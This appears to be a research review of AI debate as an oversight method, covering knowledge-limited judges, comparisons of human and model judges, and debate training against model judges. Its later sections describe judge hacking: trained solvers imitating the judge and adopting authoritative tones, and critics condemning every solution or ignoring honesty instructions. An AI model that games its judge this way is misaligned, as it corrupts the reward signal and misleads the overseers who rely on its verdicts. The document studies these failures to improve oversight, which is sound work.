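A historical model can be trained without later knowledge only to the extent that its library is accurately dated. An early version of talkie had knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the current one has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues blame misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals dated in the library by their first volume.

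Such leaks seem to be rare. Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The conversational version of talkie gave correct information about 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For TypewriterLM, the figures were 20% and 0.6%. The result for talkie is stronger evidence of low leakage, because TypewriterLM also failed to give correct information about most events before its cutoff.

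The usual tests on a trained model can also miss rare leaks. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 Chinese books selected as older than 1840. The first collection, dated by a common rule of thumb, contained twentieth-century text, and an audit of the corrected collection still found material from after 1840. Liu then measured how surprising historical events were to the model, relative to a modern model. By this measure, events after 1840 were 1.38 times as surprising as events up to 1820, which suggests that the cutoff had largely worked. However, none of the tests on the model revealed the contamination that the audit had found in the books.

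Leaked knowledge from after the training cutoff matters less for a debate experiment than for a historian. A leak about 1964 is harmless if the question concerns a program written in 2026. The experimenter can choose questions far past the cutoff and check the judge's unaided accuracy on them.

Teaching a historical model to converse can also introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude to chat with talkie and rate its replies, and an earlier version of talkie began to answer in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by building every training reply from the words of a pre-1913 document. Training a historical model to judge debates would raise the same problem, since the practice debates would probably come from modern models.

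### The weak judge returns

Removing knowledge was meant to keep a strong model's reasoning while taking away its answers. The filtered, dated and historical models described above have at most 13 billion parameters, and they bring back the problem of a judge that can't follow an argument. Qwen3-4B beats every historical model in the table above on all three tests, yet it gained nothing from debate when it judged code in Elasky and colleagues' study. A less capable judge that never learned the answers could easily gain nothing either, and that null result would be weak evidence about debate.

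*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests checking in advance whether its two conditions for a useful debate hold. With a filtered or historical judge, the critic would probably be better at spotting wrong answers, but the judge might well fail to verify the critic's claims.

This may change as the models grow. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is one of the judges for which Kenton and colleagues found a small benefit from debate when no text was hidden from the judge. For now, if the judge only needs to be ignorant of particular events, the most practical choice is a current model asked about events after its training cutoff.

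No published debate experiment appears to have used a judge trained on data with a subject filtered out, a historical model as the judge, or questions deliberately drawn from after the judge's training cutoff. The last column of the table is therefore mostly empty.

| Method | Where the knowledge still resides | Cost | Main failure | Evidence in debate experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | In the weights, intact | A few lines of instructions | The judge uses what it knows, or exaggerates its ignorance | Judges with personas or induced beliefs; no comparison with people who lacked the knowledge |
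| Unlearning | Often still in the weights, but harder to reach | Minutes to hours of further training | Related text may revive the knowledge, or the judge can't use what debaters tell it | None |
| Exclusion | Only in documents the filter missed | A full training run, about 15,600 GPU hours at 6.9 billion parameters | The judge is small and reasons poorly | None |
| Recent cutoff | Nowhere, if the stated date is right | Writing and checking new questions | Some events are predictable, and the ignorance covers only recent events | None |
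| Historical cutoff | Only in misdated or annotated text | A full training run, plus dating and transcribing old text | The judge reasons poorly and is ignorant of far too much | None |

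## Do human and model judges reach the same results on the same debates?

Unlike most of the substitutes in the table above, ordinary language models have judged many debates. In three studies, people and models judged the same kinds of question, about hidden stories, disputed claims about COVID-19, and little-known technology. In all three, people were right more often after debates than after consultancies. Model judges mostly produced the same ranking, but their accuracy often differed from people's.

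### Stories hidden from both kinds of judge

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. The recruits practised for a week on 24 easy questions, seeing the right answer each time, then judged 24 hard questions without seeing the answers. The researchers kept 21 recruits, dropping those who often disagreed with the consensus or wrote poor explanations. They chose this method to avoid using the correct answers to select judges. But a later check showed that ranking people by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so the 21 were probably still more accurate than the average recruit.

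These judges also had a lot of practice, making 2,362 judgements, or about 112 each, over five weeks of trial experiments. The main test began on December 20, 2023, and ran for four weeks, with 47 questions and 953 judgements.

In static sessions, the judge read a finished transcript of three rounds, while in interactive sessions the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. In static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo asked the consultant questions in the judge's place. Static transcripts are useful for comparing judges because a person and a model can read the same text, whereas a judge who asks questions changes what the experts say next.

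| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Human and model judges were both more accurate after debates than after consultancies, but people were more accurate than the model in both settings, by 12 points after debates and 24 points after consultancies. On a larger set of 400 questions, every model judge tested was also more accurate after debates than after consultancies.

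Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over the unaided baseline for both human judges and GPT-4-Turbo. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for the human judges but only 6 for the model. Using only the model judge would therefore have overstated debate's lead over consultancy for human judges, giving 22 points instead of 10.

GPT-4-Turbo probably accepted the consultant's answer too readily. A judge who always does so is right half the time, close to the model's 54%. Khan and colleagues also noticed that model judges sometimes gave weight to quotations they had been told not to trust. Dishonest consultants fooled people too, but usually by withholding evidence. In 74% of the consultancies that people got wrong, the judge had failed to get a key passage from the consultant. Only 14% involved a judge who believed a consultant who offered no plausible evidence.

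For the model, debate recovered

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 0.62

of the gap between the unaided and informed baselines. The human figure is less certain because the 21 judges never took the test with the stories in front of them. Khan and colleagues borrowed an upper baseline of 89% from earlier readers of QuALITY's hard questions. With that baseline, debate recovered

(88 − 60) / (89 − 60) = 0.97

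But 89% is too low for the upper baseline, because the researchers had kept only questions that every earlier reader with enough time got right. If people with the story would have scored 95%, the human judges recovered 0.80 of the gap; at 100%, they recovered 0.70. The lower baseline of 60% is also uncertain because it comes from 24 other questions. Judges who had read a debate about a story could no longer answer questions about it unaided. People probably recovered more of the gap than the model did, but how much more is unclear from these figures.

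The accuracy gap between people and the model also depends on the judges' preparation. The people had weeks of practice, while the model judged each transcript without access to earlier ones. Adding two to four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points, half of the gap. Combining verdicts widened the gap again. Weighting several people's votes by their confidence raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, whereas a majority vote of GPT-4-Turbo's repeated verdicts added about four points. Part of the human gain may come from the debaters, because each person had read a separate debate on the question, and better quotations in one could make up for poor ones in another.

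People and models also differed in calibration. GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident when it read the transcripts that people had judged, while people were underconfident after debates. An overseer who discarded static-debate verdicts in which the person was less than 75% sure would have kept 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were right.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o acted as debater and consultant and could cite reference sources. The study ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

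Debate raised human accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. The results by prior belief were:

| Judges' prior views | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was larger for the mainstream group (15.2 points, compared with 4.7 for sceptics) because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate.

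The mainstream group's losses came largely from believing dishonest consultants. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges still had the right answer at the end in 39.5% of 76 sessions, compared with 60.9% of 64 sessions for sceptics. This may be because people who trust official advice are also more inclined to trust a confident expert with citations. But the evidence for any real difference between the groups is weak. Sceptics' 4.7-point lead for debate was not statistically significant, and neither was the test of whether prior belief changed the effect of the protocol (p = 0.13).

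The researchers then tried four kinds of model judge: GPT-4o with no persona, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B with no persona, and two versions of GPT-4o with personas copied from the participants. The debaters could read and adapt to the personas in only one of those two versions.

People and all four kinds of model judge were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Models without a persona were also about as accurate as people after debate, with GPT-4o right 69.8% of the time and Qwen 70.7%. This is the closest match between human and model accuracy in the three studies, but it may be partly luck. The GPT-4o judge was the same model as the debaters and had presumably been trained on a lot of text about COVID-19, so it was a poor stand-in for a non-expert. Debate's advantage over consultancy was also larger with Qwen than with people (19 points compared with 10), as it was with GPT-4-Turbo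 on the hidden stories.

Besides making GPT-4o more accurate than the people they described, personas changed how often the model and the person gave the same verdict:

| Protocol | GPT-4o without persona | GPT-4o with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 52.2% | 64.7% |
| Debate | 67.9% | 66.1% |

The persona made GPT-4o's verdicts noticeably more like people's in consultancy but not in debate. In debate, agreement with sceptics fell from 70.4% to 64.8%, even though a persona should help most with people whose views differ from the model's own. GPT-4o without personas would have been a better substitute for these participants in debates, on both accuracy and agreement.

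### Little-known technology

Carro and colleagues chose ten technologies that few people know much about, such as exascale computing and the 3D printing of organs. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built one. The participant then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. After reading two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate the specific statements, the participant chose again.

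Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but the evidence is limited because that condition had only 92 participants. Nineteen of them changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. The final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. In consultancy, which had 80 participants, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between the protocols could easily be due to chance.

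Outside this condition, another 232 people in the study read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other judges. Of all 324 people, 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. Fifty-eight corrected a wrong answer and 25 abandoned a right one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Debate therefore probably did help people, but by about ten percentage points rather than sixteen.

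Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that judged both protocols, became slightly less confident after both. Its final accuracy was two to three points higher with debate than with consultancy, whether or not the researchers had given it a belief. Debate also ranked higher for people, but the model's differences are so small that they are weak evidence about which protocol is better.

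### Giving a model a false belief

About half of the human participants started with the false general statement, but the models usually started with the true one. To make the two groups comparable, Carro and colleagues tried to give models false beliefs. The simplest method was a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. The prompt stated the belief and added, "You should respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions." Other judges received a true belief the same way.

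With three small open-weight models, the researchers also tried two other methods. Persona prompting added a random set of demographic details to the prompt. Persona capping changed the model's activations. The researchers had the model answer questions as a particular character, such as a research scientist or someone with a lifelong fear of flying, and compared its activations with those of the ordinary assistant. The average difference gave a direction, *v*, scaled to length 1. While the model judged a debate, they adjusted the activations *h* in eight middle layers using

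new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *h* · *v* measures how far the activations already point towards the character, and τ is the minimum the researchers wanted. When τ is 5, the formula changes nothing if *h* · *v* is 5 or more. If *h* · *v* is 2, the formula adds 3 × *v*, which brings *h* · *v* up to 5.

Capping was the weakest method. On its own, it produced a specific answer that matched the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the system prompt and 79% for all three methods together. None of them produced a small model that gained significantly from debate.

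The larger models received their beliefs only through the system prompt. The table shows how often judges were right before and after a debate.

| Judge | Started with true belief | Started with false belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
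| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

People with a false belief gained the most, but there were only 45 of them, and the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards the false answer.

One possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. They told model judges to respond from the assigned perspective, to take their earlier answer into account, and "Do not rely on general knowledge or external information beyond these inputs." Judges could revise the assigned belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory, in which case the results partly reflect how each model resolved the conflict. Human participants received no instruction to defend their beliefs and only had to avoid looking things up.

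A model might be told to judge as someone who believes that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft, then asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights or only funded research. The second answer fits the role better, although the model may reject it as false outside the role. The debate makes the fit more obvious, because the researchers required the dishonest debater to argue from the premise that no such aircraft existed. A model that follows its role should therefore become less accurate after the debate. If its assigned belief is true, its accuracy should rise, as GPT-5.2's did from 86% to 99%.

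The starting answers also suggest that the models were role-playing. People's specific answers matched their general beliefs 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models with assigned beliefs. A person can think that supersonic aircraft don't exist and still half-remember Concorde, but the models mostly kept to the beliefs they were assigned. This failure is the opposite of leakage, where a model's own knowledge shows through its role.

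Obedience to the instructions can't explain all the results, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o corrected some false beliefs. But when a model has been told what to believe, its failure to change its answer is poor evidence that debate cannot correct a mistaken model. A better test would use questions that the model gets wrong without being told what to believe.

### How different were people and models?

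Carro and colleagues also ran the models without assigned beliefs, which comes closer to that test. The difficulty is that the five larger models began with between 85% and 93% of their answers right. The most that debate could add was 7 to 15 points, whereas people had room to gain almost 60. Comparing total gains therefore favours people. It is fairer to ask how often judges who were wrong changed to the right answer, and how often judges who were right were misled. The study's counts allow this calculation:

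| Judge | Right before → after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% → 58% | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 43% (13 of 30) | 1% (2 of 168) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 43% (6 of 14) | 0% (0 of 184) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 63% (10 of 16) | 6% (11 of 180) |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 30% (8 of 27) | 6% (11 of 171) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 18% (5 of 28) | 10% (17 of 162) |

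On this measure, most of the difference between people and the larger models disappears. Three of the five models corrected a larger share of their errors than people did, and GPT-4o corrected nearly as large a share. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 63% of its errors but still lost accuracy overall, because it started with so many right answers that could change to wrong ones. The percentages are rough, because there were few errors and each debate appears twice, once in each order. The models also made their errors on different questions from people, probably harder ones. Still, these figures give little reason to think people are much better than strong models at learning from a debate.

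Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception. It corrected few errors and lost more right answers than any other model in the table.

The three small models started at 68% to 74% accuracy, which left them more room to improve, but all of them did worse after the debates. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, the only statistically significant decline of the three. Much of the decline came from position bias. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the honest debater's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when the researchers tested it with assigned beliefs.

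The contrast in the title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* holds up best for small models that are too easily swayed by order. For the larger models, it mostly reflects how much they already knew. Carro and colleagues compare their results with the hidden-story experiment and suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief.

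### The same order with different scores

A model can agree with people about which of two things is better and still give them very different scores than people do. The clearest example comes from ratings of single speeches in *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025). The study used 631 speeches on 76 controversial topics, 152 by expert human debaters and the rest by various automatic systems. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it worked as an opening speech in favour of its topic, and the researchers gave 23 models the same task.

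They measured agreement on ranking with a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. In its basic form,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose people give three speeches average scores of 4.2, 3.6 and 3.1, and a model gives them 4, 2 and 1. All three pairs are in the same order, so tau is 1, although the model scores the last speech about two points lower than people do.

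Larger models also generally ranked the real speeches more as people did, but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B gave the human debaters' speeches about 4 on average, as people did. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Its scores for good and bad speeches were therefore further apart than people's. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models may be more decisive, and that averaging fifteen people's scores smooths out extreme opinions.

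The researchers also used weighted kappa, which measures how closely two judges' scores match beyond what chance would produce. Llama-3.1-8B did better than the larger Llama-3.1-70B on kappa but worse on tau, which compares only how the judges rank the speeches. The smaller model therefore seems the better substitute when an experimenter wants scores close to a person's, and the larger one when the experimenter only wants to know which speeches were better.

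Model judges that agree with people on old material may not agree with them on new material. The five best model judges all rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts, but no people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches. The models' record on much weaker automatic speeches doesn't show whether people would share that preference. These ratings also measure the quality of a speech, not whether its conclusion is true, so they are only indirect evidence about debate judges.

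### Level, ranking and trend

Evidence about trends is the scarcest, because an experimenter has to vary the debaters' strength and show the debates to both kinds of judge. Khan and colleagues did this on a small scale. In their experiments with model judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. They then had people judge debates between two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Human accuracy was lower than in any of their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where it ranged from 86% to 92%, so the trend ran in the same direction for human and model judges.

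Human and model judges differed on the details. Model judges had rated Claude 2.1 as only 62 Elo points less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and GPT-3.5 as another 139 points lower. With human judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 gave very similar results. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. These debates also used different questions from the main test, so harder questions may explain some of the fall in accuracy.

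| Task | Level | Ranking | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories | No, people were more accurate | Yes, debate beat consultancy | Direction only |
| COVID-19 claims | Yes without personas, no with them | Yes, debate beat consultancy | Not tested |
| Little-known technology | No, the larger models knew too much | Same order, but differences too small to trust | Not tested |
| Quality of speeches | No, strong models gave lower scores | Yes for most larger models | Not tested |

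Agreement between human and model judges on rankings has the best support, especially when the debaters have evidence that the judge can't see. Agreement on levels appeared only for COVID-19 claims, and it disappeared when a persona was added. Model judges' results are also an unreliable measure of how much debate outperforms consultancy. The gap was about twice the human figure for GPT-4-Turbo on the stories and for Qwen on the COVID-19 claims.

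Even the evidence that human and model judges rank protocols the same way is narrow, because the rankings in the table all compare debate with consultancy. These protocols differ so much that a fairly crude judge might rank them correctly. Researchers more often need to choose between versions of debate, and on that choice human and model judges have disagreed at least once. People who judged hidden stories were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, but letting a model question the debaters lowered the accuracy of model judges. A researcher who relied on those models would have wrongly rejected interactive debate as harmful to human judges' accuracy.

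## What happens when debaters are optimised against a model judge?

In the comparisons so far, the debaters have been models whose training was already complete. Experimenters told them to win (Carro and colleagues reminded them that "winning the game is the primary objective"), and some also kept the best of several drafts. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdicts as the reward, so each verdict changes how the debaters argue in later debates.

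Debate training almost has to use a model judge, because people are too slow to supply enough verdicts. *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs with 512 debates at every step. A run of 100 steps costs about $250 and needs 51,200 verdicts, more than a hundred times as many as Michael and colleagues collected from people. With a model judge, the debaters may learn to win through the judge's systematic errors instead of through better arguments (judge hacking).

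### How a few mistakes become many

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to mathematics problems, of which 60 are right. The judge accepts 54 of the right ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so 86 of its verdicts are correct. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the 62 the judge accepted. If most of the eight wrong ones contain a confident statement that the author has double-checked the result, the model will write that statement more often. The judge might accept 16 wrong solutions in the next batch, and 30 in a later one. The judge has not changed, but the 86% figure no longer describes its accuracy because training has shifted the solutions towards the kind it gets wrong.

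When a model works alone, the judge's mistaken acceptances cause most of the harm, because a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward. Mistaken acceptances are also more common in some experiments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 conditions. Adding a critic makes mistaken rejections exploitable too, because the critic earns a reward for each one.

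An experimenter can optimise against a judge without training anything, by drawing several answers from a model and keeping the one the judge scores highest. This is best-of-*n* selection. If the judge ranks a pool of *N* answers from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), and the experimenter draws *n* of them with replacement, the chance of ending up with the answer at rank *r* is

(*r* / *N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1) / *N*)ⁿ

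Suppose the answer the judge rates highest out of 50 is wrong. A single random draw selects it 2% of the time, best-of-10 selects it 18% of the time, and best-of-20 selects it 33% of the time.

Selection can only pick answers that the model already writes occasionally. Training changes the model's weights in many small steps and, as Wells and colleagues point out, can lead to behaviour that the original model would almost never have produced. Training can also carry a trick from one question to the next, whereas selection starts afresh each time. Selection is therefore a milder test of what training might do, and it requires fewer resources.

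### Keeping the best of many drafts

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) used selection to study 28 questions, which covered programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results with a single "yes" or "no".

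On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made accuracy fall as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection without a critic already improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On the formal proofs, a critic reduced judge hacking but a rebuttal lowered accuracy. Letting the solver think for longer did not explain debate's gains on programming and puzzles, though it did better than debate on the proofs.

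Choosing the most persuasive critiques barely changed overall accuracy, but two programming problems suggest that it helped in some cases and hurt in others. On one, a weak critique found no input that made a wrong program fail, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique found such an input, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. On the other problem, even the best critic couldn't find a failing input, so the most persuasive critique was no more informative than the rest, and selecting it lowered accuracy. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a good deal, while picking the harshest critique mostly didn't.

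The judge in these experiments gave one-word verdicts, and the debaters had no hidden reasoning. Arcadia Alignment also notes that training might find tricks that work across many questions, and that selection cannot reveal such tricks.

### From a first success to training at scale

Early attempts to train debaters found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first significant gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a language model to argue about stories hidden from the judge, assigning it the wrong answer half the time, and the judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

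In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of work, Michael explained that the model judge in an earlier experiment had accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Making a consultant more persuasive could only make such a judge worse, so a poor result for consultancy was partly due to the judge. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a judge whose confidence matched how often it was right.

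They measured whether the judge became more accurate. For a developer, it usually matters more whether the trained model's own answers improve, because people will use the model without running a debate each time. Three later studies measure that.

### The DeepMind experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is the most thorough of the three. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) works like RLHF, but a model gives the ratings. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

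In the debate version, Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. One model plays both parts and learns from both. The judge votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. In the comparison version, the judge sees only Alice's solution. A third version uses the answer key as the reward, to show roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge.

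The judge could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so the judge was weaker than the debaters for most of the run, as intended.

#### Measuring the judge's decline

The researchers measured judge hacking by the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let *a* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *b* the wrong answers it accepts, *c* the right answers it rejects and *d* the wrong answers it rejects. Then

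judge correlation = (*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*))

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. The following figures are invented.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | Judge correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 87% | 0.69 |
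| Late in training | 68 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 0.89 | 77% | 0.40 |

The model solves no more problems late in training than it did at the start, but its reward has risen by 0.20, so someone who watched only the reward would think training was going well. The judge's accuracy falls by only ten points because most answers are right, so the correlation shows the damage more clearly.

Without a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily while the reward rose. The accuracy of the model's answers rose and then declined. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

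At their best points, the model trained without a critic answered 72.63% of new problems correctly, the model trained by debate 74.74%, and the model trained on the answer key 77.30%. Taking the first figure as the lower baseline and the last as the upper one,

gap recovered = (0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 = 0.45

The gain was therefore about two percentage points, based on four runs with debate and three without. The upper baseline comes from only one run with the answer key, and a slightly different value would change the 0.45 noticeably. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

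They consider the stability more important than the higher peak. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and a developer with one would not need a judge. Without one, the developer would have to choose a stopping point without knowing where the peak is, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer than one that soon declines.

#### What the models learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to write remarks that imitated the judge or an opponent. Such remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. Alice also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

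With a critic present, Alice mostly didn't learn these tricks, although she still skipped steps. Bob learned to point out real gaps in her reasoning and to quibble over how the problem was worded. His default instructions were to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but late in training he rarely conceded. The reward for winning had overridden his instructions, and he behaved the same way whether he was told to be honest or to attack as strongly as possible. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she also learned to ignore the instruction, since solving the problem was an easier way to win.

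These results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary experiments with no word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. They now think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players. But even a 150-word limit prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly, which is one purpose of debate.

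Teaching Bob to be useful was also harder than teaching him to win. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob according to the answer key. He became fairly good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

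They also tried two ways of protecting the judge without a critic. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy.

### Critics that object to everything

Wells and colleagues ran a broadly similar experiment, training Qwen3-30B on the harder problems from a well-known collection of competition mathematics, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In their longer debate format, the proposer could reply to the critic, but the critic spoke last.

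With this judge, the proposer's solutions became more accurate during training. They improved more with debate than without a critic, but less than with the answer key. Meanwhile, the judge became much worse at assessing solutions. After about 50 training steps with the longer debate, it rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms. Sometimes the critic first agreed with the proposer, then denounced the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, the same pattern appeared more slowly.

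A model can improve while its judge deteriorates because the training method compares solutions to the same problem with each other, so right solutions only need to receive a higher average reward than wrong ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of solutions are right, and that the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 84% of the time. After the critic turns hostile, the judge accepts only 50% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and its verdicts are correct 58% of the time. The average reward for a right solution is still 0.40 higher than for a wrong one, compared with 0.50 before, so training still favours solving the problem. The damage would become serious if the hostile critic made the judge reject every solution, because right and wrong ones would then receive the same reward.

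Wells and colleagues suggest that a proposer's answers might be good enough to use even if the critic is dishonest. That may be acceptable in mathematics, but it is less reassuring if people also want to rely on the critic, for example to explain what is wrong with a piece of code.

#### Why did the two experiments differ?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty. In their view, Qwen3-30B had nearly mastered the easier problems before training, as solver and critic, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind model still had a lot to learn about mathematics, so it could earn reward by getting better at it. The DeepMind team also used more capable models and trained all their weights.

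This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate instead. Their critic earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was right, and it always spoke last. They expect the same behaviour with other models and tasks.

The DeepMind results give that view some support. Bob had the same incentive and the last word in the main version, and he too dominated the game until the researchers limited how much he could write. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per speech, several times more than 150 words. Length may therefore explain part of the difference between the two experiments, along with the difficulty of the problems.

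The evidence from Wells and colleagues is also thinner. Their main results, which they describe as signs of life, come from one run of each version, and they worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic.

The studies also disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic, instructed to attack, did as well as an optimised one. In the DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, training Alice, the solver, against a frozen critic was no better than training her with no critic. A frozen critic may be good enough for selecting among solutions from an unchanged model, but fall behind when the solver is trained against it and has thousands of chances to learn what it misses. If so, tests based on selection will overstate how safe a frozen critic is.

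### Does the judge's quality matter more, or the gap?

The experiments described so far deliberately used a weak judge. That judge might be easy to hack because it is weaker than the model in training, or simply because it is a poor judge. A developer needs to know which, because if the judge is simply poor, a better one helps even if the debaters improve just as much, but if the problem is the gap in ability, the judge has to improve along with the debaters.

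In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations. He trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems against eight judges, in 12 combinations. There was no critic. The judge saw the problem and the solution, and the reward was based on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

Wang measured a judge's quality before training by how often it scored a right solution above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. He then calculated

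fooled fraction = (wrong answers accepted later − wrong answers accepted at first) / (1 − wrong answers accepted at first)

with each quantity expressed as a share of all wrong answers. If a judge accepts 27% of wrong answers at first and 89% later, the fooled fraction is 0.85. These are the results for the smaller model with five of the judges.

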